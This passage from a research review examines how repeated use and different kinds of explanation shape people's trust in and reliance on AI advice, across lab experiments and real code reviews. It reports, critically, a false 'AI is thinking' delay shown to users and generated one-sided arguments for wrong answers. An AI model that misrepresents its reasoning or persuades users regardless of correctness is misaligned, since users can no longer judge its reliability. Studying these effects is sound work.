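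However, how people adjusted their estimates depended on the next task. Compared with people who moved on to grammar, those who moved to travel planning adjusted their estimates upwards by about 7 points, and those who moved to picture questions by about 9 points.

Biswas and colleagues describe the carry-over as a departure from rationality. Their benchmark is a user who forgets the earlier task completely, because the tasks are unrelated. This premise is hard to accept. The tasks differ, but the same system performs all of them, and a system that is unusually good at one thing may well be better than average at others. If accuracy varies equally widely on both tasks, a sensible starting estimate would be:

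usual accuracy on the new task + r × (accuracy on the old task − usual accuracy on the old task)

Here r is the correlation between systems' accuracy on the two tasks. If r is 0.3, a user who found the system 20 points better than average at grammar should expect it to be 6 points better than average at planning trips. The user should disregard the grammar results entirely only if r is zero. The measured carry-over of about 0.3 would be roughly right if the correlation were modest, although a user who has seen only ten trials should carry over slightly less than the formula implies.

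The carry-over misled people in this experiment because of how the researchers had set up the tasks. Everyone saw one task with 30% accuracy, one with 60% and one with 90%. After the 30% task, the other two averaged 75%, and after the 90% task they averaged 45%, so a good record was a reason to expect worse. Participants had no way of knowing this, and their expectations could have been sensible for the AI products people use outside the experiment.

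Richardson and colleagues, cited by Biswas and colleagues, provide better evidence of an irrational spillover. They found that poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms, which shared ability cannot easily explain. A direct test would give two groups the same sequence of tasks and results, but tell one group that a different company's system was handling each task. Any carry-over that remained in that group would be much harder to defend as rational.

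### Experience without the right answers

Ventura and colleagues' experiment came closest to actual use of a system that explains its predictions. Their 418 participants saw 15 skin-lesion predictions, each with a pixel map and a reliability score that reflected how similar the image was to the model's training data.

The researchers expected participants' ratings to move closer to the system's real performance as they saw more cases, but found no evidence that this happened. The study does not rule out learning, because its statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable estimates. More importantly, participants never learned which predictions were right, so it would have been surprising if their calibration had improved much. They could notice that a prediction had a low reliability score, or that the map highlighted skin outside the lesion, but not that the system had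 just missed a melanoma.

Participants had also received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth showed one of each and warned that a small rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the system's outputs. People who received this warning rated their trust at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who saw no examples. Candour about weaknesses may have made the system seem more trustworthy, or the extra information may have made people feel they understood it.

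The cases people saw seemed to matter far more for calibration than the introduction did. Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the system's performance on the set of cases that person saw. For trust ratings, the set of cases accounted for about 31% of the variance in this distance, and the introduction accounted for about 3% more.

Part of that difference is automatic. If everyone gave a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, those whose set had an accuracy of 70% would look perfectly calibrated, and those whose set had an accuracy of 50% would be 20 points off. The set would then explain all of the variance in calibration, even though nobody had responded to it. The raw ratings avoid this problem. In those, the set of cases accounted for 6.4% of the variance in trust and the introduction for a further 5.4%, so what people heard beforehand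 mattered almost as much as the cases they saw.

Kovach and colleagues ran a much longer session, also without right answers. Their 377 participants estimated the chance that the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. These beliefs are about the person in the photograph, not the AI, so a revision measures reliance on the advice.

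People left their estimate unchanged 78.6% of the time. Often they had no need to change it, because the advice agreed with what they already thought. When it disagreed, the size of the revision depended on how sure they had been. To see whether the revisions were reasonable, one can compare them with Bayes' rule, using the AI's real error rates and assuming that its mistakes were unrelated to the participant's own:

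| First estimate that the person was over 21 | Advice | Average revised estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 32% | 7% |
| About 45% | Over 21 | About 53% | 69% |
| 98% | Under 21 | 78% | 91% |

Participants revised their beliefs too little when they were unsure and too much when they were almost certain. The slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found is therefore not a general pattern in how people respond to AI. The large revisions may have been reasonable, because first estimates were on the correct side of 21 only 62% of the time, so many participants who felt almost certain had probably been overconfident.

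The advice was right for 76% of the photographs. After seeing it, participants were right 66% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. They did not see the right answers, so they could not learn this from experience. Neither their accuracy nor their use of the advice changed detectably over the 160 photographs.

About half of the participants read instructions that gave the AI's accuracy and described it as better than that of most people. They also saw the AI's success rates for each age group beside every piece of advice. Yet they used the advice in much the same way as the other participants. At the end, they estimated the AI's overall accuracy at 68%, compared with 67% among those who had received no figures.

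### What feedback users need in order to learn

People learned in the experiments that revealed the right answers, but showed no clear sign of learning in the others. This pattern is plausible, but it comes from comparing studies that differ in task, length and measures. *The Belief Update Gate* cites two studies that offer more direct evidence. Lu and Yin found that people with little feedback on a system's performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can lead them to rely on it too much or too little. Ahn and colleagues found that outcome feedback can affect trust more than interpretability does.

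To learn which of an AI's answers to doubt, users need to find out whether each answer was right and have some sign that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In the study by Biswas and colleagues, participants could learn how often the AI was right on a task but had no sign of which answers to doubt. The control group in the betting experiment had a confidence score that separated right answers from wrong ones, and they learned from feedback how to read it. Explanations could also provide such a sign. For example, a user might learn that the system is usually wrong when its explanation highlights the background of an image, provided that this is true and she finds out the results. Ventura and colleagues gave people many such signs but no results to check them against.

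Users also need more results than a short session provides. In ten trials, a system that is 60% accurate will be right four to eight times about 90% of the time. Learning where a system fails takes even longer, because users need enough results for each kind of case. When the trainee at the credit union reached the fifth applicant, she had seen the system judge only one other person with several loans, and it had been right about him.

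Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running tally, such as eight out of ten factual answers verified in the current session, and separate reliability indicators for each kind of task. A tally could help people who do not notice or remember the results. The large share of unchanged beliefs makes this idea attractive, but the researchers have not tested it. If people already know the results and are rounding the beliefs they report, a tally would change little.

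In some kinds of work, users see the results anyway. A programmer can run AI-written code and see within seconds whether it works. In other work, the results arrive late or only for some cases. The trainee was working with old applications, so she could look up what every borrower had done. Once she starts approving real loans, she will find out what happened only for the applicants she accepts. If the system wrongly predicts that someone will default and she turns them down, she will never learn that the prediction was wrong.

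## Experiments that vary the explanations within a session

To measure how much explanations matter to users who also see a series of outputs, researchers show people the same or similar outputs with different explanations. Some experiments give each participant one kind of explanation throughout, while others change the explanations during the session, for instance after the user's trust drops or the model is updated.

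### Faithful words and random words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied a classifier's accuracy and the quality of its explanations separately. Participants first labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. Then, with the classifier's help, they labelled 15 tweets described as "very similar". These were actually the same tweets, so the researchers could see which labels each person changed.

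Three versions of the system were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. The researchers built the 3% version by training the best classifier on reversed labels. Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet that were almost always enough on their own to produce the same output. Others saw four random words highlighted, and the rest saw no highlighting. Nobody told participants which outputs were right, but most people can judge whether a tweet is offensive. The table shows average trust on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 5, for 286 people.

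| Accuracy of the system | Faithful words | Random words | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust most, and none of the explanations raised trust at any accuracy level. With the best classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even the faithful highlighting clashed with how people expect a system to reason, because the classifier relies on statistical patterns. With the 76% classifier, only the random highlighting lowered trust. Those participants saw three or four mistakes, and the nonsensical highlighting gave them another reason to doubt the classifier.

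The worst classifier was exactly as predictable as the best one, since anyone who reversed its outputs would have been right 97% of the time. Participants still rated it much less predictable. They seem to have learned only that it was usually wrong, even when the highlighted words were faithful.

People's behaviour did not match their questionnaire answers. With the best classifier, people who saw faithful words switched from a right label to the system's wrong one at 36% of opportunities, compared with 17% for random words and 6% for no explanation. But that classifier made at most about one mistake per person, and each condition had about 32 people, so the gap between 36% and 6% may be a difference of ten people.

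In Kahr and colleagues' first experiment on legal cases, human-like explanations raised trust in the accurate model but had no general effect on trust. A sentence that reads like a lawyer's reasoning may fit people's expectations better than four coloured words.

### Explanations that teach the user about the task

An explanation can also change what the user believes about the world. The trainee at the credit union learned from a rule that having several other loans is a bad sign, a lesson she could have applied without the system. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports two experiments on this kind of learning.

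In the first, 607 laypeople decided whether to invest 10 units of money with a series of borrowers. A borrower who repaid would double the investor's money, and one who didn't would leave her with nothing. The borrowers were real people who had already made their choices, and participants saw ten of their traits, such as patience and competitiveness. The experiment had three stages:

1. Ten decisions without help.
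2. Twenty decisions with an AI's prediction. Half the design added an explanation from LIME, which used coloured bars to show how much each trait counted for or against repayment.
3. The ten borrowers from the first stage again, without help.

Participants got no feedback on their decisions. The table shows how often they made the choice that paid best.

| What people saw in the second stage | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
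|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

People with explanations did worse than people with predictions alone, and they continued to do worse after the AI was removed. The difference came mainly from decisions about very competitive borrowers. The explanations' bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against repayment. When the AI still predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people with predictions alone. The prediction already took competitiveness into account, so anyone who overruled it for that reason was counting the trait twice.

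The explanations had a lasting effect only where they matched what people already partly believed. At the start, people gave the most weight to agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be nearly irrelevant. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars, then returned to their earlier weighting. They had also given some weight to competitiveness and patience, in the same direction as the explanations. After seeing the bars, they weighted competitiveness 149% more and patience 59% more, even without the AI. Predictions alone produced no significant lasting change in any of these weights.

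### Confirmation bias, or reasonable doubt

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. Bauer and colleagues asked 153 German property professionals how much each of three features of an apartment added to or subtracted from its price per square metre: its city, whether it had a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The participants then priced eight apartments with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions plus the amount in euros that each feature had contributed. Afterwards they stated their beliefs again.

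Beliefs moved by about €165 on average without explanations and by €299 with them. They moved further when the explanation and the expert's earlier belief had the same sign, for example when both had a balcony raising the price. An explanation worth €600 shifted a later belief by about €280 if the signs matched and by €180 if they differed. For beliefs that experts held confidently, the same calculation gives about €270 and €90.

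Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias and argue that a person who followed Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether it confirmed or contradicted her beliefs. That is true only if she knows how reliable the explanations are. Otherwise, an explanation that contradicts something she knows well is evidence against the system. An estate agent who reads that balconies lower prices can reasonably conclude that the AI has made a mistake. The participants never learned whether the AI's reasons were right, so the experiment cannot distinguish bias from reasonable doubt about the AI.

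The role of confidence is also uncertain. The asymmetry was clear for confident beliefs and not statistically significant for the others, but the difference between those two results is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

The experts finally priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market, without any help. The explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne had shown a difference of about €1,270 per square metre between districts with many and few Green voters. Experts who had seen those explanations priced the Chemnitz apartment at €6,092 if the district had many Green voters and €3,140 if it had few, a gap of nearly €3,000. Among experts without an AI, the gap was about €480. Each average comes from a small group, so the exact figures are unreliable, and the explanations did not measurably change the accuracy of the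 Chemnitz estimates. A belief about house prices carried over to a city the AI had never covered, much as trust carried over to a new task in Biswas and colleagues' experiment.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

An explanation that makes people more willing to accept an output should help users who are too sceptical and harm those who are too trusting. A system that could detect which kind of user it had could choose its explanations accordingly. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this idea with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms.

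Each session had 30 problems. For each one, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The system used each rating as its measure of the participant's trust for the next problem. In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI. The simulated version with accurate confidence was right 71% of the time, and the overconfident version was right 64% of the time.

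A first experiment without explanations confirmed that doctors' trust predicted how much they relied on the AI in the next problem. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then had the system respond to ratings of 4 or below and of 9 or 10. A supporting explanation gave three or four sentences in favour of the AI's answer. A counter-explanation gave one or two reasons why that answer might be wrong. The results below cover problems where the user initially disagreed with the AI.

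| User's last trust rating | What the system did | Result at those moments |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or below | Showed a supporting explanation | Under-reliance fell by 13–31%, accuracy rose by 10–19% |
| 9 or 10 | Showed a counter-explanation | Over-reliance fell by 10–23%, accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| 4 or below | Displayed "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before its answer | No clear benefit |
| 9 or 10 | Made the user wait ten seconds before her final answer | Less over-reliance, higher accuracy |

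Showing an explanation every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw a supporting explanation made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. In the science task with the better AI, constant explanations made low-trust users reject even more correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see every explanation also see many misleading ones and stop believing them. Constant counter-explanations also backfired among trusting users of the overconfident AI.

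Using both kinds of explanation in one session, each at a different level of user trust, gave the best overall accuracy in both tasks. The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which generated arguments for and against its own answers. When users' trust was low or high, their accuracy rose from 58% to 68%.

These effects are large for such a simple rule, but two features of the design may inflate them. First, users who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Some of the benefit may come from slowing down, because a forced wait alone helped when trust was high, and no condition tested it alone when trust was low. Second, the comparison includes only answers given when trust was low or high, and the explanations could affect which answers those were. If a good explanation raises someone's trust rating from 4 to 6, her later answers drop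 out of the low-trust results. Each condition also had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople, so a few unusual participants could change the results considerably.

The method also requires asking people to rate their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the session's history instead, using five methods that ranged from the AI's accuracy on the last five problems to a fitted regression. The estimates' correlations with people's ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods detected low or high trust well. They scored at most 0.5 on a measure where 1 means finding every such moment without false alarms. A system that relied on these estimates would often show the wrong kind of explanation.

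### Could adapting to trust mislead users?

A supporting explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, whether or not it is correct. The researchers had GPT-4o write one for every option, including the wrong ones, so sceptical users often read one-sided arguments for a wrong answer. The benefit might only be that users were persuaded by a system that was usually right.

The science task offers a way to check this. Participants were right 67% of the time without help, and the better AI was right 71% of the time. The simulation drew the AI's errors at random, so they had no connection with people's own errors. With two options per question, the share of disagreements in which the AI was right should be about:

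(0.71 × 0.33) ÷ (0.71 × 0.33 + 0.29 × 0.67) = 55%

For the overconfident AI, the same calculation gives 47%. Yet the largest improvements came with this AI, so users must have found the explanations more convincing when the answer was right, at least for school science, where a layperson can often follow the argument. If explanations had persuaded people to switch in 30 more of every 100 disagreements, whoever was right, accuracy in those disagreements would have risen by about 3 points with the better AI and fallen by about 2 points with the overconfident one.

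Counter-explanations could also mislead users about how difficult a case is. They appear because the user's trust is high, whether or not the AI is particularly uncertain about the case. Two doctors with the same patient could see different explanations, one giving reasons for a diagnosis of bronchitis and the other giving reasons against it. A doctor who took the reasons against as a sign of a difficult case would be wrong, because they were shown in response to her own last trust rating.

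High trust may also be deserved. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a user who rates her trust at 9 is well calibrated, and regularly giving her reasons to doubt the AI could lead her into mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the system's actual reliability instead of using a fixed threshold. That comparison would require good evidence of how reliable the system is on the user's own cases.

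The "AI is thinking" message was false, since the system did no extra reasoning during the ten seconds. It didn't help, but if it had, developers would have had a reason to deceive users for the users' own good. Developers could also use the same ratings to raise trust for commercial reasons. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose such manipulation and recommend telling users that the system is tracking their trust. Their experiments did not compare users who knew this with users who did not, and a user who knew that her own rating had triggered the caveats might well ignore them.

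### Explanations that change after an update

An update can change the reasons for a model's predictions without changing the predictions. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) isolated that case. In its first experiment, 361 people judged whether 30 mushrooms were poisonous. For each mushroom, they made a guess, saw the AI's prediction and the two features that contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer. They never learned which answers were right.

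The first 15 mushrooms repeated three patterns, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills leading to "poisonous". The researchers then announced an update to the model. Everyone saw the same predictions for the remaining 15 mushrooms, but one group saw the same two features highlighted that the old model would have highlighted, another usually saw one of them, and the last usually saw neither.

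Participants noticed the change only faintly. Those whose explanations had changed almost completely reported about 0.2 standard deviations more change than those whose explanations had stayed the same, and this difference was uncertain. One reason is that few had learned the old patterns. Halfway through, only 98 of the 361 participants correctly answered three questions about them. Among all participants, changing the explanations had no reliable effect on reliance, reported trust or satisfaction.

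Among the 98 who had learned the patterns, people who perceived more change tended to think the new model was more accurate, and those who thought so trusted it more. They may assume that an update improves the model and take a visible change as proof. However, this is a correlation between opinions, and there was no measurable overall effect on trust.

The second experiment used loans, a subject people already have ideas about. In one version, the old model's explanations were based on the applicant's state and the month in which a loan or credit account began, and the updated models' explanations replaced some or all of these with income, credit score and loan amount. The other version reversed the change. Users reported more trust and satisfaction when the new reasons fitted their common sense better than the old ones, and less when they fitted it worse. Again, there was no reliable effect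 on reliance.

That null result is weaker than it sounds because Wang and Yin measured reliance by the agreement fraction, which could make it hard to detect a modest change in how often people switched to the AI's answer. The difference in reported trust still matters for anyone who updates a model, because users may welcome a version with more familiar reasons even if its answers are no better.

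### Contradictions inside an explanation

Audits show that language models sometimes contradict themselves, but users can take a contradiction as a warning only if they notice it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Participants treated inconsistencies as a sign of unreliability. One complained that ChatGPT did not answer simple questions consistently and concluded, "I don't trust it as much."

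In the main experiment, 308 participants answered difficult questions using responses from a fictional language model called Theta. The responses varied by question in whether they were right, included an explanation, and linked to sources. The explanations were arguments for the answer, and the researchers did not assume that they described how the model had reached it.

Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. People relied less on these answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation.

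So a visible contradiction can more than cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation. But this evidence comes from only three explanations, and their inconsistencies arose naturally, so the affected questions may have differed in other ways. All three explanations accompanied wrong answers, so it is unclear whether a contradiction would also make people reject a right one. Each contradiction was also within a single response, with both statements on the screen at once. A conflict between the explanations for a user's first and third queries is harder to spot because the user has to remember the earlier one.

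### Do users compare explanations at all?

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, ran into this problem when they set out to compare forms of explanation and found that many participants hardly looked at them. Their analysis covers 283 people who predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. For each student, participants made a first choice, saw the suggestion of an AI that was right on 11 of the 15, and then made a final choice, without ever learning the right answer. Most also saw which facts about the student had influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or a text.

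People took about half as long over the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one. In 45% of all cases, they spent less than five seconds on the final choice. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong option in one explanation. Everyone who saw that explanation had already chosen the same answer as the AI, and 87% of them did not follow the instruction.

None of this proves that people ignored the explanations. Someone who has nothing to reconsider will finish sooner, and a participant could have read the odd instruction and decided not to follow it. Spillner and colleagues think they hid the test too well. They also found that people who decided quickly were about as accurate as people who took longer, so the fast ones were not clicking at random.

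Skimming an explanation that confirms one's first choice can be sensible. Participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, an answer on which both agreed would be right about 84% of the time, so an explanation would have fewer errors to correct. But users who skim don't examine the errors they share with the AI, or the right answers that the AI reached for bad reasons.

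This matters for any theory in which users check one explanation against another. To notice a conflict, a user has to take in both explanations, and the earlier one will often have come with an output that she had no reason to question. The rule at the trainee's first query confirmed her guess, so if she had been like most of Spillner and colleagues' participants, she might have barely read it. She would have read the rule at the third query more carefully because the system disagreed with her, but it would have been the only rule about income and loans she had taken in, so she would not have noticed a conflict.

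Wang and Yin's results are consistent with this, since most participants could not recall all three patterns after seeing them repeatedly. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) likewise report in *When AI Persuades* that trust in each answer depended mainly on the current explanation, with little carry-over between tasks, although repeatedly detecting misleading explanations gradually eroded trust and runs of good ones restored it.

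Reading an explanation closely did not guarantee good judgement either. Text explanations held people's attention longest and were the most persuasive. Participants with no previous experience of AI who saw text explanations switched to the AI's answer in 77% of disagreements when it was right and 73% when it was wrong. The texts described which facts the model had weighted, but readers can't easily tell from that whether the weights are sensible. Srinivasan and Thomason's explanations contained arguments about the science itself, which users could check.

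### Explanations before the output, and explanations on request

Users have less reason to skip an explanation shown before the AI's output, because it can't yet confirm or contradict their choice. In *When to Explain?*, Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024) tested the timing of explanations with 303 people, some of whom used an AI whose performance was biased. Explanations before the output seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, while explanations after it seemed most valuable when the AI was not. People who saw both tended to report better-calibrated trust whether or not the AI was biased, despite the repetition.

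These results measure how well calibrated people thought their trust was. *When to Explain?* therefore offers a reason to try early explanations where bias is likely, but a second explanation could make users feel better informed without helping them spot errors. The best timing may also depend on how busy the user is. In *Timing Matters*, a study of autonomous systems, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues note that earlier research favours explaining an action in advance, but that the best moment remains unclear, especially when workload varies.

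A system can also let users ask for the explanations they want. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He et al., 2025) compared a conversational interface for explanations with a dashboard that displayed them. The paper reports that conversation could improve understanding and trust, but users of both interfaces clearly over-relied on the AI. Using language-model agents to make the conversation more fluent increased over-reliance further. He et al. suspect that both interfaces gave people an illusion of understanding the system in depth.

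Conversation also helps only if people keep asking questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw an explanation or sources were more confident in their answers and said they were less likely to ask a follow-up question. People may therefore stop after the first explanation, before they could see the system contradict itself.

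## Observations of longer and real-world use

Almost all the experiments so far took place in a single session, on tasks the researchers chose. Someone who uses an AI system at work comes back to it the next day with a backlog and habits from the day before. Studies of longer use can capture this, but researchers usually have less control over them, which makes it harder to say why trust changed.

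### Writing an essay with a chatbot

Even half an hour of free use differs from a series of fixed cases, because users decide what to ask. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with help from a chatbot that used the language model GPT-4.1 and had no explanation feature. Participants sent as many prompts as they liked, 4.7 on average. After each turn, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the essay alone.

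Trust rose by 0.11 points per turn, while confidence fell by about the same amount. For 76.5% of participants, though, trust stayed within a point or so of its starting level, and for 15.6% it ended at least two points higher. Park and colleagues note that the large rises came mainly from people who began with low trust. This is partly due to the scale, since nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can rise by two points. The starting question was also about language models and academic writing in general, while the later ones were about the specific model and essay.

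Park and colleagues suggest that trust grew because an essay has no single right answer and revisions take effort to check, so users judge by fluency and see every fluent reply as a success. In the Beta model, a user who sees almost no failures can only gain trust. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no comparison group that wrote alone or with a worse model, so it cannot show that the model's replies caused either trend. People writing alone under a 30-minute limit might also lose confidence.

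The loss of confidence may matter more than the gain in trust. Less confident people delegated more tasks in Biswas and colleagues' experiment, so reliance could grow during a session even if trust didn't change. In the essay study, participants whose confidence fell by two points or more asked the model to edit their text more often than those whose confidence was stable, and their essays contained more of the model's wording. Those who lost confidence and then regained it asked for feedback more often than those who never regained it. Asking for edits may lower people's confidence, or people who have lost confidence may ask for more edits.

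### Five days of advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first had no information about the user, the second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire the user had filled in beforehand.

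Participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence rose by 0.14 points per session, and so did their ratings of its usefulness. They also became more willing to act on its advice. Competence and usefulness ratings rose at similar rates in all three groups. Because participants were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, this is good evidence that personalisation did not cause the rise in perceived competence.

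It is weaker evidence that repeated use was the cause, because everyone had five sessions and there was no comparison group. Each day also brought a new topic, and some topics may suit a chatbot better than others. People who disliked the chatbot may have dropped out. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers only people who did. However, ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change over the five days, so participants were not just giving higher marks to everything.

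The study also does not show whether the rise was deserved. The version without personal information had the same abilities on the fifth day as on the first, but users may have started with too low an opinion of it. The researchers tested over-reliance by counting how many impossible suggestions people accepted from an AI when listing new uses for a household object. Personalisation made no detectable difference. They ran this test only after the last session, so it cannot show whether five days of use made people less critical.

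### Reviewing code written by AI agents

Software projects offer records of real work over months. An AI coding agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and a human reviewer approves it, asks for changes or only comments. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 such reviews from the first seven months of 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. The table compares the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth.

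| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of reviewers' records to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments fell by 22% between the first and last tenths, and the number of words fell by 28%. While 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same.

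Yu and colleagues consider three readings:

- **Justified trust.** Reviewers learned from experience that the agents' code was good, or the code got better, and they approved more of it for that reason.
- **Workload.** Reviewers had a growing backlog, left agents' pull requests waiting and eventually let them through.
- **Habituation.** After many uneventful reviews, reviewers stopped looking closely.

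They favour habituation as the explanation, with growing workload as a contributing cause. Several of their checks rule out simpler explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller. Approvals of code by human authors in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. Approval also seemed to depend more on how many agent pull requests a person had reviewed than on the date.

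None of these checks separates habituation from justified trust, so Yu and colleagues rely on reviewers' comments. They argue that with justified trust alone, people would approve more code but inspect it as thoroughly as before. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose approval rate was stable wrote as many as before. Across all reviewers, the correlation between the change in approval rate and the change in comments per review was −0.56.

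The argument has a gap, because comments are a poor measure of how carefully reviewers read the code. A reviewer who reads every line of a flawless change has nothing to write. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would approve more of it and comment less, which matches the observed pattern. Some loss of scrutiny could also be sensible, since a source that has proved reliable needs less checking.

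The evidence that experience mattered more than the date is also weaker than it seems. Each reviewer's experience increases as time passes, and half of the reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Experience could also improve the code itself, if people learn which tasks to give an agent.

The workload interpretation is based mainly on waiting times. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of that time was probably spent in the queue, so it is little evidence of how long anyone spent reading. Later reviews were also hardly more likely to end in approval.

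Yu and colleagues do not rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified, because they did not measure the code's quality and the agents received updates during the period. Records of later bugs would help. A more direct test would be to plant known faults in some pull requests and check whether experienced reviewers miss more of them. So far, the data show that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that their judgement got worse.

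Habituation could also weaken safeguards against over-reliance. De Jong argues that people who often see the same prompt to reflect may learn to answer it without thinking, as they learn to dismiss repeated security warnings. This is a concern for systems that show counter-explanations whenever trust is high. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this approach over only 30 problems.

### Separating the first use from the accumulated effect

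In the chatbot and code studies, everyone's exposure grew as time passed, so the effects of exposure and of time are hard to tell apart. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a way to separate them in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance had addressed the possibility that users change as they gain experience with the tool.

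Their method compares people who face the same kind of decision at the same time but have different histories with the tool. Suppose the credit union gives its loan officers old applications to judge, so that the right answers are known, and randomly decides who has the AI system in which weeks. These invented figures are for week 5:

| History with the system | Correct decisions in week 5 |
|---|---|
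| Never had it | 70% |
| Has it for the first time in week 5 | 80% |
| Has had it since week 1 | 74% |
| Had it in weeks 1 to 4, then lost it | 66% |

Four effects follow:

- **The immediate effect** is the benefit of getting the system for the first time in week 5: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- **The habituation effect** is the difference that earlier exposure makes to people who have the system now: 74 − 80 = −6 points.
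- **The global effect** compares constant use with no use: 74 − 70 = +4 points, which is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- **The skilling effect** is what earlier use does to people who no longer have the system: 66 − 70 = −4 points. A negative value suggests that they have lost some of their own skill.

A trial that compared only constant use with no use would show a modest benefit of 4 points. It would not show that the system helps newcomers a good deal and that most of this help disappears with use. The credit union might then look for a better model, even though its officers need training instead.

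The method also separates habituation from other changes over time. Suppose that in week 1, officers were right 78% of the time with the system and 64% without it, a benefit of 14 points. By week 5, the benefit of constant use has fallen to 4 points. Of that 10-point drop, 4 points come from a fall in the immediate effect from 14 to 10, because officers without the system had improved on their own and it had less to add. The other 6 points come from earlier exposure to the system. Someone who followed only the officers with the system would see accuracy fall from 78% to 74% and would underestimate the harm from exposure, because practice was also improving everyone's decisions.

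"Habituation" here means any effect of earlier exposure, good or bad, which is broader than its meaning in the code study. A positive value could mean that users had learned which outputs to doubt. A negative value could mean that they had begun to accept everything or to ignore everything, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

A stepped double wedge experiment assigns people to groups that have the tool at different times. With five periods, there are ten groups: one that always has the tool, one that never does, four that start without it and four that start with it. In each of periods 2 to 5, one group receives the tool and another loses it. Random assignment makes the groups comparable. The system also records the recommendations it would have made to people who cannot see them, so researchers could measure agreement with the system, as well as accuracy, in every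 group.

A common alternative is to show the tool on a random half of each person's decisions. This is cheaper, but every participant has only about half the exposure of a regular user. Wang and Baiocchi derive the resulting error for a model in which people agree with the AI more the longer they use it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, access to it immediately raises agreement by 10 points, and long use adds another 20. In their model, constant use eventually raises accuracy by 18 points, but the cheaper trial would measure a gain of only 12.

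A trial with ten groups needs many participants. In simulations of the same model, the double wedge needed at least about 175 people to estimate the overall benefit more accurately than the cheaper trial when exposure had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when it had a weak one. The method also assumes the tool stays the same throughout and participants don't influence one another. Code review violates both assumptions, because the agents received updates and reviewers on a project can read each other's comments. The five-day chatbot study would have suited the method better if some people had first talked to the chatbot on the fifth day.

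### Explanations over several days

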